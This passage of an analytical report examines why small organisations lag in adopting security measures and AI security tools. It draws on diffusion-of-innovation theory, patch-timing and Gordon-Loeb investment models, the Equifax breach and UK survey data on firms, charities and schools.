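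Rapid progress can also hurt slow adopters. Rogers observes that by the time laggards adopt an innovation, a newer one may have replaced it. If a new kind of security tool made the old one obsolete every three years, only 29% of the slow group in the example would have each tool by the time it became obsolete. This is less of a problem when improvements arrive through a subscription the organisation already has, because it then gets a better model without having to make a new decision.

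### Why protection is hard to sell

Some innovations spread faster than others among the same people. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) explains much of this difference by five attributes of the innovations, and stresses that what matters is how potential adopters perceive them. The table applies these attributes to two AI tools that the clinic might buy.

| Attribute | Meaning | AI writing assistant | AI patching tool |
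|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it seems than what it replaces | Saves time on every letter | Reduces the chance of an attack that may never come |
| Compatibility | How well it fits existing habits, values and needs | Works with the letters staff already write | Needs administrator rights and may disturb old software |
| Complexity, which slows adoption | How hard it seems to understand and use | Takes instructions in plain language | Needs someone to approve repairs and deal with failures |
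| Trialability | How easily people can test it on a small scale | One person can try it in an afternoon | The clinic can try it on one computer, but the other eight stay exposed |
| Observability | How easily others can see the results | Anyone can read the letter | When it works, nothing happens |

Rogers calls measures such as vaccination, insurance and seat belts preventive innovations, because people adopt them to avoid something that might happen later. These innovations spread especially slowly, since their benefit comes at an unknown time and is hard to see. Most security measures are preventive innovations. A trial on one computer can show that a patch does not break the booking system, but can hardly show that it prevented an attack.

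An organisation can learn little from its own experience about whether a security measure works, whereas a corn farmer can compare two fields at harvest. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and a security measure halves it. Over ten years, 82% of firms without the measure would have no break-in, compared with 90% of firms with it, so most owners would see the same result either way. With 100 firms in each group, there would be about 18 victims without the measure and 10 with it. An insurer might notice that difference, but a clinic that looks at two or three of its neighbours would not.

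Organisations can be slow to adopt an innovation even when the evidence for it is clear. In 1601 James Lancaster, an English sea captain, gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships to prevent scurvy. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 sailors on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the middle of the voyage. The naval physician James Lind confirmed the value of citrus fruit in 1747, but the Royal Navy did not adopt it for all long voyages until 1795. Rogers attributes the delay partly to competing remedies and to Lind's modest standing. During the same period the navy readily accepted new ships and guns. News travelled slowly then, so the delay of nearly two centuries does not predict how long organisations will take to adopt software. But the case shows that an organisation can adopt some innovations quickly and still neglect prevention.

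Even an inexpensive measure can fail if it is incompatible with what people already believe. A health worker in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas spent two years urging people to boil their drinking water but persuaded only 11 of 200 families, because local custom held that boiled water was for the sick. Staff may resist patching in a similar but milder way if they have learned to leave a working machine alone. That belief is not unreasonable if an update once stopped the prescription printer from working.

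### AI use in American firms

The best figures on how many American firms use AI come from the US Census Bureau. It asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and since November 2025 the question has covered any business function. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms did so between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked, so the results could be biased if AI users were more or less willing than others to answer.

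AI use varied widely by firm size and industry in spring 2026. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and below 20% of those with four or fewer. The share was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% overall.

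Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. This looks like the early years of the worked example, when the gap is widening. But six months of data cannot show whether small firms will catch up later or level off at a lower rate of use. Size also explains only part of the difference. Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the smallest firms use AI more than their size alone would suggest, possibly because many of them are young.

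Bonney and colleagues found that most firms using AI (57%) used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). IT is the closest published category to security, though it includes much else. The IT figure implies that only about 7% of all firms used AI in IT, but some firms probably run security products that contain AI and don't consider themselves AI users. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many firms AI protects, but it does show that a firm's general use of AI is weak evidence that it uses AI for security.

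AI has nevertheless spread quickly by historical standards. McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Adoption in America* that fewer than 6% of American firms used any of five AI-related technologies in 2018. The technologies and questions have changed since then, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 18%. But even on the Census Bureau's earlier and narrower question, use grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Allen also reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. In the industries Mansfield studied, it took 5 to 10 years for half of the firms to begin using an innovation. The comparison is loose, since it compares workers with firms and cheap software with heavy machinery, but it is a reason not to assume that AI must spread as slowly as those innovations did.

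In another survey, from November 2025, senior leaders' answers implied that 78% of the American labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks this differs from the Census Bureau's 18% mainly because the surveys count different things and sample different firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure only to 32%, though, so the wording of the questions or the people who answer them must also matter a good deal. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

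Employees sometimes start using AI before their employer adopts it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function, and that some of this use happened without formal adoption. Allen reports that early surveys also found staff using AI without the knowledge or approval of managers or the IT department. Writing assistants can spread quickly this way, since a receptionist can draft a letter with AI on her own phone. Patching with AI spreads much less this way, because she lacks the administrator rights it requires.

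### Attackers as adopters

Criminals also have to adopt AI before it helps them, and Rogers' attributes suggest many will do so readily. An attacker can try a tool on one target and lose little if it fails. Success is easy to observe, because the attacker gets into a system or receives a ransom. A small gang needs no maintenance window or committee approval. Absorptive capacity still matters, since a beginner may not know what to do inside a company's network, but an AI model can supply some of that knowledge.

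The main reason for criminals to delay adopting AI is that their existing methods still work. If stolen passwords and year-old flaws get them into enough systems, AI offers a smaller relative advantage. That may change as defenders improve. Slow adoption by most criminals also protects defenders only partly, because one fast group can sell its exploit to the rest.

Nobody surveys criminals the way the Census Bureau surveys firms, so the evidence from 2026 is indirect. Mandiant's findings for 2025 show that some attackers had adopted AI, but not what share. They also provide little evidence about the stronger models released during 2026.

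Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but found that the share known to have been exploited had stayed near 1.4%.

At a steady 1.4%, the number of exploited vulnerabilities would rise from about 670 of the 48,172 that Qualys counted for 2025 to about 1,400 of 100,000. If attackers had been able to exploit only a fixed number of flaws, the share should have fallen to about 0.7%. Attackers may therefore have exploited more flaws roughly in proportion to the number available, and AI could be one reason, but better detection of attacks could produce the same figures. The share for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws published in the autumn.

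The 1.4% does not measure how many criminals use AI, how fast they attack or how many victims they reach. Criminals could use AI to write convincing emails or sort stolen files without changing it. If AI helped them break into ten times as many firms through the same 1,400 flaws, the share would still be 1.4%.

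## Why organisations leave available protection unused

A patch for the clinic's booking system may cost nothing to download and take an hour to install, yet the clinic may still be running the old version a year later. The practice manager may have decided, perhaps rightly, that the patch was not worth the trouble. Or the clinic may have decided to install it but never did, because nobody remembered one of the computers or everyone thought it was someone else's job. A cheaper tool can change a decision not to patch, but it does much less for a clinic that has decided to patch and has lost track of its machines.

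### The risk of a bad patch

Patches sometimes break the systems they are meant to protect, and one faulty update in 2024 stopped computers around the world. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treat the choice of date as a balance between two risks. A new patch may contain a fault that nobody has noticed yet. As other people install it, that risk falls, but meanwhile attackers learn about the flaw and share tools for exploiting it. On this account an administrator should patch as soon as

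F(t) × R + E ≤ A(t) × B.

An organisation deciding when to install a patch must compare the cost of installing it, plus the expected cost of recovering if it is faulty, with the expected cost of recovering from a break-in if the machine stays unpatched. The chances of a faulty patch and of a break-in both depend on how many days have passed since the patch was released. Suppose a clinic would pay ten times as much to recover from a break-in as from a faulty patch, and installation costs almost nothing. If the patch has a 2% chance of being faulty, the clinic should install it once the chance of a break-in reaches 0.2%, because the expected costs are then about equal.

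This rule picks the day when the two risks are equal, which is not quite the day when their sum is smallest. To minimise the sum, the clinic should wait only while each extra day lowers the risk of a bad patch by more than it raises the risk of a break-in. Under either approach, the clinic should patch earlier when attackers get faster.

Beattie and colleagues studied patches for 112 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001 and found that software makers later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches (18%). Half of those problems came to light within 17.5 days, though one took 500. They suggested installing patches after 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of faults slowed at about those points, and called late patching a rational choice. The sample is small and very old, and a revised patch did not necessarily harm everyone who had installed the original. The advice also depends on other people installing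 patches sooner, as Beattie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

Waiting 30 days to install a patch is hard to defend when attackers are already using the flaw, but it is still reasonable for many other flaws, since attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities. AI could shorten the sensible wait by testing patches more thoroughly before anyone installs them. However, the AI-written patches in the 1Password study often failed, so a clinic whose supplier relies on such patches has more reason to wait and let others try them first.

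Organisations also differ in how much an interruption harms them. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams model the timing of patches in large organisations as a trade-off between confidentiality and availability (whether systems work when people need them). A hospital that needs a scanner tonight should give availability more weight than a company that mainly stores records. Regulation can also delay patches. As Beattie and colleagues point out, the US Food and Drug Administration requires known configurations for some certified medical systems, so a clinic may not be free to update its ultrasound machine when it likes.

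### How much security is worth buying

Economists usually approach the wider question of security spending through a model by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let λ be the loss from a break-in, t the chance that someone attacks during the period, and v the chance that an attack succeeds against the firm's present defences. The firm's expected loss is then vtλ. If it spends a further amount z on security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

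(v − S(z, v))tλ − z.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always helps, but that each dollar helps less than the one before. For two broad families of the function S, they prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the extra spending.

In the simplest case, S is v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The best spending is then

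z* = (√(αvtλ) − 1)/α,

or zero if that is negative, and it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. Suppose a break-in would cost the clinic $400,000, attackers have a 5% chance of trying in a given year, and half of all attempts would succeed. The clinic has a 2.5% chance of a break-in and an expected loss of $10,000. Suppose also that spending $10,000 would halve an attacker's chance of success, so α is 1/10,000. The formula then gives zero. The first dollar would save the clinic only a dollar, and every later one would save less. A clinic that spends nothing more on security is making the best choice for itself, if these numbers are right.

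The 37% limit does not always hold. Gordon and Loeb assumed a single threat, a firm that cares only about average losses, and no fixed costs. They left open whether the limit held for other functions relating security spending to the risk of a breach. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that satisfy all the original assumptions but justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one smoothness condition brings the figure close to 100%. This happens when each dollar buys nearly as much protection as the last until the risk has almost gone, because the firm then has no reason to stop early.

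*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the 37% rule also assumes a firm can find the best measures for any given sum, which the clinic cannot do. The model also assumes that attackers do not react to the firm's defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest, and finds that Gordon and Loeb's model then generally recommends too little investment in defence. Neither limitation overturns the basic result that a firm can be right to leave some protection unbought.

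In Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions, very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. In one example, where tλ is $400,000, extra spending is not worthwhile if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of success, because the system is already fairly safe, or more than about a 70% chance, because spending achieves too little. An old machine whose maker no longer supplies patches could fall into the second group. The organisations most in need of protection may therefore have the weakest financial reason to buy it. If AI doubled the protection that each dollar buys, the upper limit would rise from about 70% to about 87%, and some of those organisations would find it worthwhile to start spending.

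### Harm that falls on others

So far the clinic has counted only its own losses. Criminals can also use leaked passwords to get into people's other accounts, and personal details to commit identity theft. Murphy and Stone, citing Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), note that companies are rarely liable for these losses and may rationally ignore them.

Suppose a break-in at the clinic would cost its patients $1.2 million on top of the clinic's own $400,000. The clinic would still do best for itself by spending nothing, but the best amount for the clinic and its patients together is $10,000. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes an extension of Gordon and Loeb's model in which counting harm to others raises the best investment by at most 37% of their expected loss. Here the patients' expected loss is $30,000,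 so the $10,000 increase is a third of it, within the 37% limit.

When an organisation leaves its computers unpatched, the harm can reach far beyond those responsible for patching them. WannaCry severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day, affecting patients who depended on computers they could neither inspect nor patch. It also spread from machine to machine, so one organisation's unpatched computer could infect others. Selfishness is a poor explanation for the health service's exposure, since it had every reason to care about its patients. In 2021 an attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol across the American South. According to Murphy and Stone, the alleged attackers said they had not intended to cause shortages.

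### Equifax, step by step

Equifax decided to patch but failed to do so. Years before its 2017 breach, an audit found eight deficiencies in its patching. The recommendations included automated patching tools, an accurate inventory of all IT assets, and a central process for patches and exceptions. Murphy and Stone think Equifax would probably have finished most or all of this in time if it had met its own deadlines. An AI tool could hardly have given better advice. It might have made the inventory cheaper to build, but Equifax already had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, so it had the means to begin.

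The Apache project announced the flaw in Struts on 6 March 2017, and the Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax. AI would have made no difference here, because the information arrived promptly and people acted on it. But they had little time, as attackers began scanning Equifax's systems for the flaw within two days of its disclosure, according to Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach* (2018).

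Equifax finished patching within days but missed an old web application. Its policy relied on employees to know the source and version of all software running on each application, and the company's systems failed to find the flaw. AI would have had the best chance of preventing the breach by finding this application. Murphy and Stone suggest that a model could have discovered the forgotten software by analysing logs and network traffic. The attackers had found the application from outside, so a tool that searched Equifax's own web addresses in the same way might have found it too.

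But an ordinary automated inventory, which the audit had recommended, would probably also have found the application. Somebody would still have had to act on the result, and Equifax had split operations and security between two executives whose staff communicated very inefficiently. A warning from an AI tool might have gone to a security team that knew about the flaw but could not patch the application, without reaching the people who could.

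The attack began on 13 May. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says the intruders entered through an online portal where consumers disputed errors in their records. They then sent at least 9,000 queries to 51 databases. GAO lists poor segmentation of the databases as one of four main factors, along with failures in identification, detection and data governance. An AI tool could have warned that a dispute portal did not need access to so many databases, but the company would still have had to separate them, and it was already behind with other projects.

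The intruders stayed for 76 days and ran thousands of unusual queries, a pattern that an AI monitor might well have noticed. Earlier detection is therefore the other point at which AI could have changed the outcome, but only if someone had connected the monitor to that part of the network, which is less likely for an application that people had forgotten. AI might also have helped the attackers. They found the flaw in March but did not begin the attack until May, and a faster attacker would have left Equifax less time to discover its mistake.

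Equifax noticed the traffic and shut the application down on 30 July. It later replaced its chief executive and its heads of security and IT, and agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation. An inventory would surely have cost far less. A similarly large breach at its competitor Experian a few years earlier had also given Equifax a clear warning. It is therefore hard to explain what happened as a sensible calculation that attackers would not bother with Equifax.

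### When being a small target stops working

For many other organisations that calculation has been roughly correct, and Murphy and Stone's argument starts from it. They infer from low security spending that the leaders of trailing-edge organisations expect either no attack or one that costs them little. An attacker who wants money will attack only if the expected return exceeds the cost. Attacks used to require skilled labour, which kept that cost high, so most badly defended firms escaped serious attacks, and a year without one gave them no reason to increase the security budget.

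AI lowers the cost of an attack by doing some of that skilled work. It also gives slow organisations less time to patch. Murphy and Stone cite a researcher who gave GPT-4 the patches for a flaw in a widely used networking library and obtained a working exploit. One of the two also exploited several serious flaws within hours with the help of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Both models are now very old. AI can also sort through internet scan results to find which organisations run the affected software, so a small firm is less likely to escape notice.

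The last part of the argument is that firms tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack. If attacks increase across the economy, many firms will look for specialists at the same time, and there are already too few. Even firms that find staff may need months or years to replace old systems. Murphy and Stone conclude that the old calculation will fail before most of these organisations have acted.

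Gordon and Loeb's model shows how much the delay matters. The table applies the model to the clinic again, assuming that AI makes attacks four times as likely. In the last column, AI also cuts the price of security to a quarter, so $2,500 buys what $10,000 did before.

| | Before AI | More attacks, no response | More attacks, best response | More attacks, cheaper security, best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
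| Chance of an attack in a year | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Extra spending on security | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Chance of a break-in | 2.5% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Expected loss from break-ins | $10,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

If the clinic does nothing, its risk of a break-in quadruples. If it does what is best for its own finances, the risk still doubles, because reducing it further would cost more than it would save. A rational clinic can therefore fall short of defensive parity. In this version of the model, the risk returns to its old level only if security becomes cheaper by the same factor as attacks become more frequent and the clinic then spends the money.

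Fixed costs could prevent even that. In the third column, the clinic pays $10,000 to reduce its expected loss by $20,000, which leaves it $10,000 better off. If it first had to pay a consultant more than $10,000 to list its machines and set up the tools, it would do better to spend nothing and accept the 10% risk.

### Is skilled labour really the limit?

The evidence that a shortage of skilled people has limited attacks is mostly indirect. Murphy and Stone cite job adverts from the ransomware group Conti, which set demanding requirements, and a 2017 study in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. Both are consistent with a labour shortage, but they do not rule out other limits on attacks.

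The difficulty of getting paid may limit criminals' profits. WannaCry spread by itself and needed hardly any labour for each victim, yet it earned only roughly a dollar per computer. If collecting money is the hard part, cheaper break-ins will increase profits less than Murphy and Stone expect. But AI may also help criminals collect money, for example by picking out the most valuable files for blackmail. And an attack that earns little can still be very costly for its victims, as WannaCry was.

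Attackers may also have held back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone argue that this restraint will weaken because a larger number of attackers would find it harder to coordinate, and attackers cannot predict how much damage they will do. Their argument seems right for loosely connected criminals, but less so for groups that depend on a government's tolerance.

The argument can still hold if labour was only one of several costs. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a one-in-ten chance of earning $20,000. Its expected return is $2,000, which does not justify $5,000 of skilled work but does justify $500. A fall in any large part of the cost would therefore make more firms worth attacking, starting with those that had been almost profitable to attack. VulnCheck's steady exploitation rate does not measure how far this has gone in 2026, because it counts flaws rather than victims.

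Murphy and Stone also assume that defenders spend little because they have judged the risk to be small, and this is at least as open to question. Leaders may equally have never thought about the risk, or have tried to act and failed. Murphy and Stone themselves call the calculation only "seemingly-rational", and doubt that its assumptions hold even today, since a single breach can devastate a business. A firm that has weighed the odds should respond when they change, but a firm like Equifax may not manage to. Equifax also held records on a large part of the American population, so it is much better evidence of organisational failure than of safety through obscurity.

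### Whether cheaper defence is enough

Murphy and Stone accept much of the obvious objection that AI makes defence cheaper as well. AI can check new code before release, keep an inventory up to date, and work out which flaws affect a particular system, so that staff can ignore the rest. In the long run they expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders, because a defender can observe its whole network while an attacker must eventually do something visible. When suppliers find and fix more flaws, trailing-edge organisations would also benefit without effort once the patches reach them.

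Murphy and Stone doubt whether these organisations will pay for the rest. Writing fixes faster does not help a firm that does not install existing ones. They also wrote in 2025 that leading models were worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. The models of late 2026 are much better at programming, so this objection has probably weakened. But someone still has to find out what the old program does for the business and accept the risk of replacing it.

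How quickly an organisation adjusts its security spending matters in its own right. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while, as may happen after someone discovers a new vulnerability, and security loses value over time unless the organisation keeps investing. In this model, an organisation that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one with a fixed plan. The model is meant for a public administration or a large corporation that can change its spending continuously. A firm that needs a year to approve a budget and another to hire someone would get little of this benefit, and would tend to strengthen its defences after the worst of the attacks had passed.

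### Obstacles to using AI security tools

AI tools bring some difficulties of their own, including running costs. Murphy and Stone warn that continual analysis by AI models could be expensive even after an organisation has installed everything. Suppose the clinic's machines produced 10 million tokens of logs a day. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, reading them all would cost $80 a day, or about $29,000 a year. That is nearly three times the $10,000 that the clinic should spend in the third column of the table. A simple filter that passed on only the most suspicious 1% would reduce the bill to about $300 a year, but it might discard the evidence of an attack.

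The cost of integration is harder to reduce. Programmers use a fairly small number of languages and frameworks, so a tool that reviews code can work for many customers with little change. But every organisation's network is different, so each must connect an inventory or monitoring tool to its own mixture of old and new systems. The clinic has no code to review and needs the tools that are hardest to standardise.

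Rules about data can also make it harder to use AI for defence. A clinic's logs and network traffic may contain patients' names and appointment details. Before sending them to an outside AI company, the clinic may need a contract, legal advice and a way to remove personal information. It could run an open-weight model on its own premises instead, but would then need suitable hardware and somebody to maintain it.

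Finally, a buyer cannot easily tell whether an AI security tool is any good. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 notes that such tools lack quality assurance, which makes them harder for defenders to adopt. In Beattie and colleagues' terms, the clinic does not know F, the chance that the tool's changes will break something. If the tool makes different changes on every network, the clinic cannot learn F by waiting to see what happens to other users. An unreliable tool with administrator rights could take down the clinic's booking system on a working day, and the practice manager would have to explain why the clinic had trusted it.

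## Which organisations fall behind, by size and sector

Most organisations in Britain are no larger than the imaginary clinic, and a good survey describes how they protect themselves. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws on interviews with a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, weighted to represent all UK businesses and registered charities. The sample therefore includes organisations that have never bought a vulnerability scanner, which Qualys' records leave out. It excludes sole traders, businesses with no online presence, and public bodies outside education.

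### Security practice by size

DSIT calls a business micro if it has fewer than 10 employees, small if it has 10 to 49, medium if it has 50 to 249, and large if it has 250 or more. With a dozen staff, the clinic is a small business. Nearly all UK businesses are micro or small, so the "all businesses" column below mainly describes them.

| Measure | All businesses | Medium | Large | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
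| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% | 20% |
| Two-factor authentication on networks or applications | 47% | 79% | 90% | 38% |
| Security training for staff in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% | 17% |
| List of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% | 29% |
| Some monitoring of systems or users | 48% | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| Outside security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% | 25% |

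Medium and large firms are too few to change the overall figures much, which implies that only about a third of micro and small firms have a 14-day patching policy. The gap is wider still for staff training, which 14% of micro firms and 84% of large firms provide.

About seven in ten businesses have no list of their critical assets, so an AI model would have little to match patches against. Such a list covers only the most important systems, so full inventories are probably rarer.

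Having a patching policy also does not prove that a firm's machines are patched. Equifax had a policy, but intruders still got in through an application it had missed. A shop with five laptops that update automatically may have no policy and still install every patch within days. The 34% is therefore the share of firms that have committed to patching within 14 days, and the share that actually does so could be higher or lower.

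The government's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, control of user access, protection against malware, and patching. The share of businesses with controls in all five fell from 29% in 2020/21 to 21% in 2024/25, and is now 24%. The share of charities fell from 20% to 13% over the five years. Businesses neglect patching most often, while between 61% and 81% have controls in each of the other four areas. Patching probably accounts for much of the shortfall, but the combined figure doesn't show which controls caused the decline.

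Smaller firms have not been catching up steadily either. In the latest year, the share of small businesses with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%, and the share that had assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41%. Both had risen the year before. Micro businesses did better, and their use of two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43%. One possible reason is that many online services now press customers to switch it on, whereas nobody outside a firm can assess its risks for it.

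### Who looks after security in a small firm

DSIT's interviewers asked to speak to the person most responsible for security. At micro firms this was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% of respondents had an IT job. At small firms it was most often an office manager, as at the clinic. At large firms, about 39% of respondents were IT directors, managers or technicians.

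Many firms make up for this by paying an outside security provider. About 44% of micro firms, 64% of small firms and 70% of medium firms have one, compared with 42% of large firms, which are more likely to employ their own specialists. A good provider can do most of what the clinic cannot. One medium-sized construction firm told DSIT that its provider had begun to search the firm's systems for vulnerabilities and fix them. If the provider adopted AI, such a firm could benefit without adopting it itself.

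But the customer then depends on work that it rarely checks. Only 12% of micro firms and 22% of small ones review the security risks that their immediate suppliers pose. Providers often manage customers' computers with remote monitoring and management software, which can itself contain flaws. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by Tenable, which sells scanners, puts this software among the three product types with the highest share of machines still unpatched against KEV flaws. An intruder who breaks into a provider's management system might reach many of its customers.

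Money is a separate problem. A small health and social care business told DSIT that, in the present economy, "we can't just say okay well here's 18 grand" for new computers. That business might use a cheap AI subscription to find out which computers to replace, but it would still have to pay for the replacements.

Outside Britain, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) also found that small organisations in its survey were twice as likely as large ones to call their own resilience insufficient. Of the small organisations, 46% reported a lack of security skills, compared with 29% of the large ones. Among organisations with insufficient resilience, 85% said they lacked critical skills and people.

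These figures are much weaker evidence than DSIT's. The 804 respondents came from 92 countries, and 544 of them were senior executives, including 316 chief information security officers. An organisation that employs a chief information security officer is already unlike the clinic. The respondents also assessed their own organisations, and someone who knows little about security may not notice what is missing. Both problems probably make small organisations look more secure than they are, so the real gap may be larger than the survey suggests.

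### Why large firms report more attacks

Small firms report fewer breaches or attacks than larger ones, which may seem surprising if they are worse protected. In DSIT's survey, 69% of large firms and 65% of medium ones had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 46% of small firms and 42% of micro ones.

Part of the explanation is that DSIT counts attacks even if the firm's defences stopped them. Phishing, in which staff receive fraudulent emails or are directed to fraudulent websites, is by far the most common kind. A firm with 1,000 inboxes has many more chances to receive a phishing email than a firm with five.

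Large firms very likely also notice more attacks, since 91% of them do some monitoring, compared with 48% of all firms. DSIT suggests that smaller organisations may be worse at identifying and reporting attacks. As a made-up example, if attackers had targeted 75% of firms of every size, but large firms noticed 92% of the time and micro firms 56%, the survey would still find attacks at 69% of large firms and 42% of micro firms.

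Better detection is unlikely to fully explain why large firms report more attacks. Some 47% of large firms had encountered criminals impersonating the firm or its staff, compared with 12% of all firms, and a well-known name is more useful to an impostor. Large firms were also more likely to report ransomware, at 7% compared with 1%. A successful ransomware attack is hard to overlook, although these figures again include failed attempts. Large firms probably attract more attacks, which fits Murphy and Stone's view that attackers have so far mostly ignored small targets.

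The survey's sector figures raise the same puzzle. In information and communication, 63% of firms reported an attack, the highest share of any sector, and 51% had a board member responsible for security. In retail and wholesale, only 31% reported an attack and 20% had such a board member. The lower share of reported attacks probably doesn't mean that retailers and wholesalers are better defended. In the same year, the share of information and communication firms that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22%, while the share reporting any attack hardly changed. The sample included only 81 of these firms, but the contrast illustrates that counting attacks is a poor way to measure harm.

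Most firms estimated that their worst attack of the year cost them nothing. In the most expensive 5% of cases, the cost was at least £4,000 for micro and small firms and at least £10,000 for medium and large ones. Those minimums work out at £800 per employee for a firm of five and £40 for a firm of 250. A small firm can therefore be attacked less often than a large one and still lose more per employee when an attack succeeds.

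### Schools and the expected ranking

State schools do better than most businesses, even though small and poorly funded organisations generally fall behind. DSIT surveyed schools separately, and the table compares their results with those of medium and large firms.

| | Primary schools | Secondary schools | Further education colleges | Universities | Medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
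| Number surveyed | 273 | 222 | 33 | 49 | 296 | 155 |
| 14-day patching policy | 45% | 62% | 73% | 84% | 56% | 73% |
| List of critical assets | 69% | 69% | 85% | 78% | 59% | 70% |
| Staff training | 72% | 77% | 91% | 92% | 54% | 84% |
| Breach or attack identified | 49% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 65% | 69% |

The samples of colleges and universities are very small, with margins of error of up to 16 percentage points for colleges and 12 for universities. The fall in colleges' patching policies from 90% to 73% in a year may therefore not reflect a real change. The school samples are more reliable, with margins of about 6 points, though DSIT did not weight them. Primary schools are clearly more likely than businesses to have a 14-day patching policy, which 34% of businesses have. Secondary schools are about level with medium firms on patching and ahead on training. Medium firms are a fairer comparison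 for them than all businesses, most of which have only a handful of staff.

One reason may be that schools answer to governors and government, and so have more cause to write policies down. That would improve their survey answers more than their patching. Even so, fewer than half of primary schools say they have the patching policy, while between 95% and 98% say they have each of the four other Cyber Essentials controls. A firewall mostly keeps working once someone has set it up, but patching needs attention every month, so a school can easily have the controls it installs once and still do badly on those that need regular work.

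Schools also vary in how closely they supervise suppliers. A respondent at one primary school said it set no security requirements for them: "I don't ask them to have anything except a pleasant telephone manner."

The World Economic Forum's results seem to contradict this picture of public bodies, but the two surveys cover different organisations. The Forum reports insufficient resilience at 23% of public-sector organisations and 37% of non-governmental ones, compared with 11% in the private sector. Schools are only one part of the public sector. DSIT's private sector consists mostly of tiny firms, whereas the executives who answered the Forum's survey probably came from much larger companies, and that difference alone could change how the sectors rank.

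### Health care, water, local government and manufacturing

The evidence of slow repair is most consistent for health care. Security Magazine describes a comparison of 13 industries based on penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system. About 13% of the findings in health care were serious, the sixth-lowest share. But health care organisations fixed only 57.4% of their serious findings, which ranked them eleventh. Transport firms fixed the largest share, 80.2%.

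These organisations took a median of 58 days to fix a serious finding, yet half of all serious findings were still open after 244 days. Both figures can be right if the median covers only findings that were eventually fixed. The patching records of earlier years can mislead in the same way. In transport, half of serious findings were fixed within 43 days. All the organisations in this comparison had paid for a test, so those that haven't may well be slower.

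Patient care and certification rules justify some of this delay, but not for systems such as payroll servers, which a hospital can restart at the weekend as easily as any other organisation can.

The evidence is thinner for water and local government. CISA (2025) analysed 7,791 organisations in critical sectors that used its vulnerability scanning service between August 2022 and August 2024. It found that adopting its recommended security practices had the most effect in health care, water, communications and government. This suggests that organisations in these sectors can improve. But all 7,791 had chosen to enrol, and a small waterworks that has never heard of the service may be less secure.

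A lack of security expertise is a particular problem in government, where 57% of public-sector organisations named it as a challenge in the World Economic Forum's survey. DSIT's main survey leaves out local councils, so there is no random sample of councils to compare with the one for schools. Councils also differ greatly in what they run, and a figure for "government" that combines a town hall with a defence ministry is of little use for judging either.

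A large manufacturer told DSIT about a different difficulty. Its machines relied on old software that would not comply with Cyber Essentials. The company had plenty of staff and presumably money, but a factory cannot patch old software if nobody makes patches for it. Replacing the software may mean replacing a working machine that cost far more than the computer inside it. One interview cannot show how many manufacturers are in this position.

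### Half the flaws in 270 days or 426

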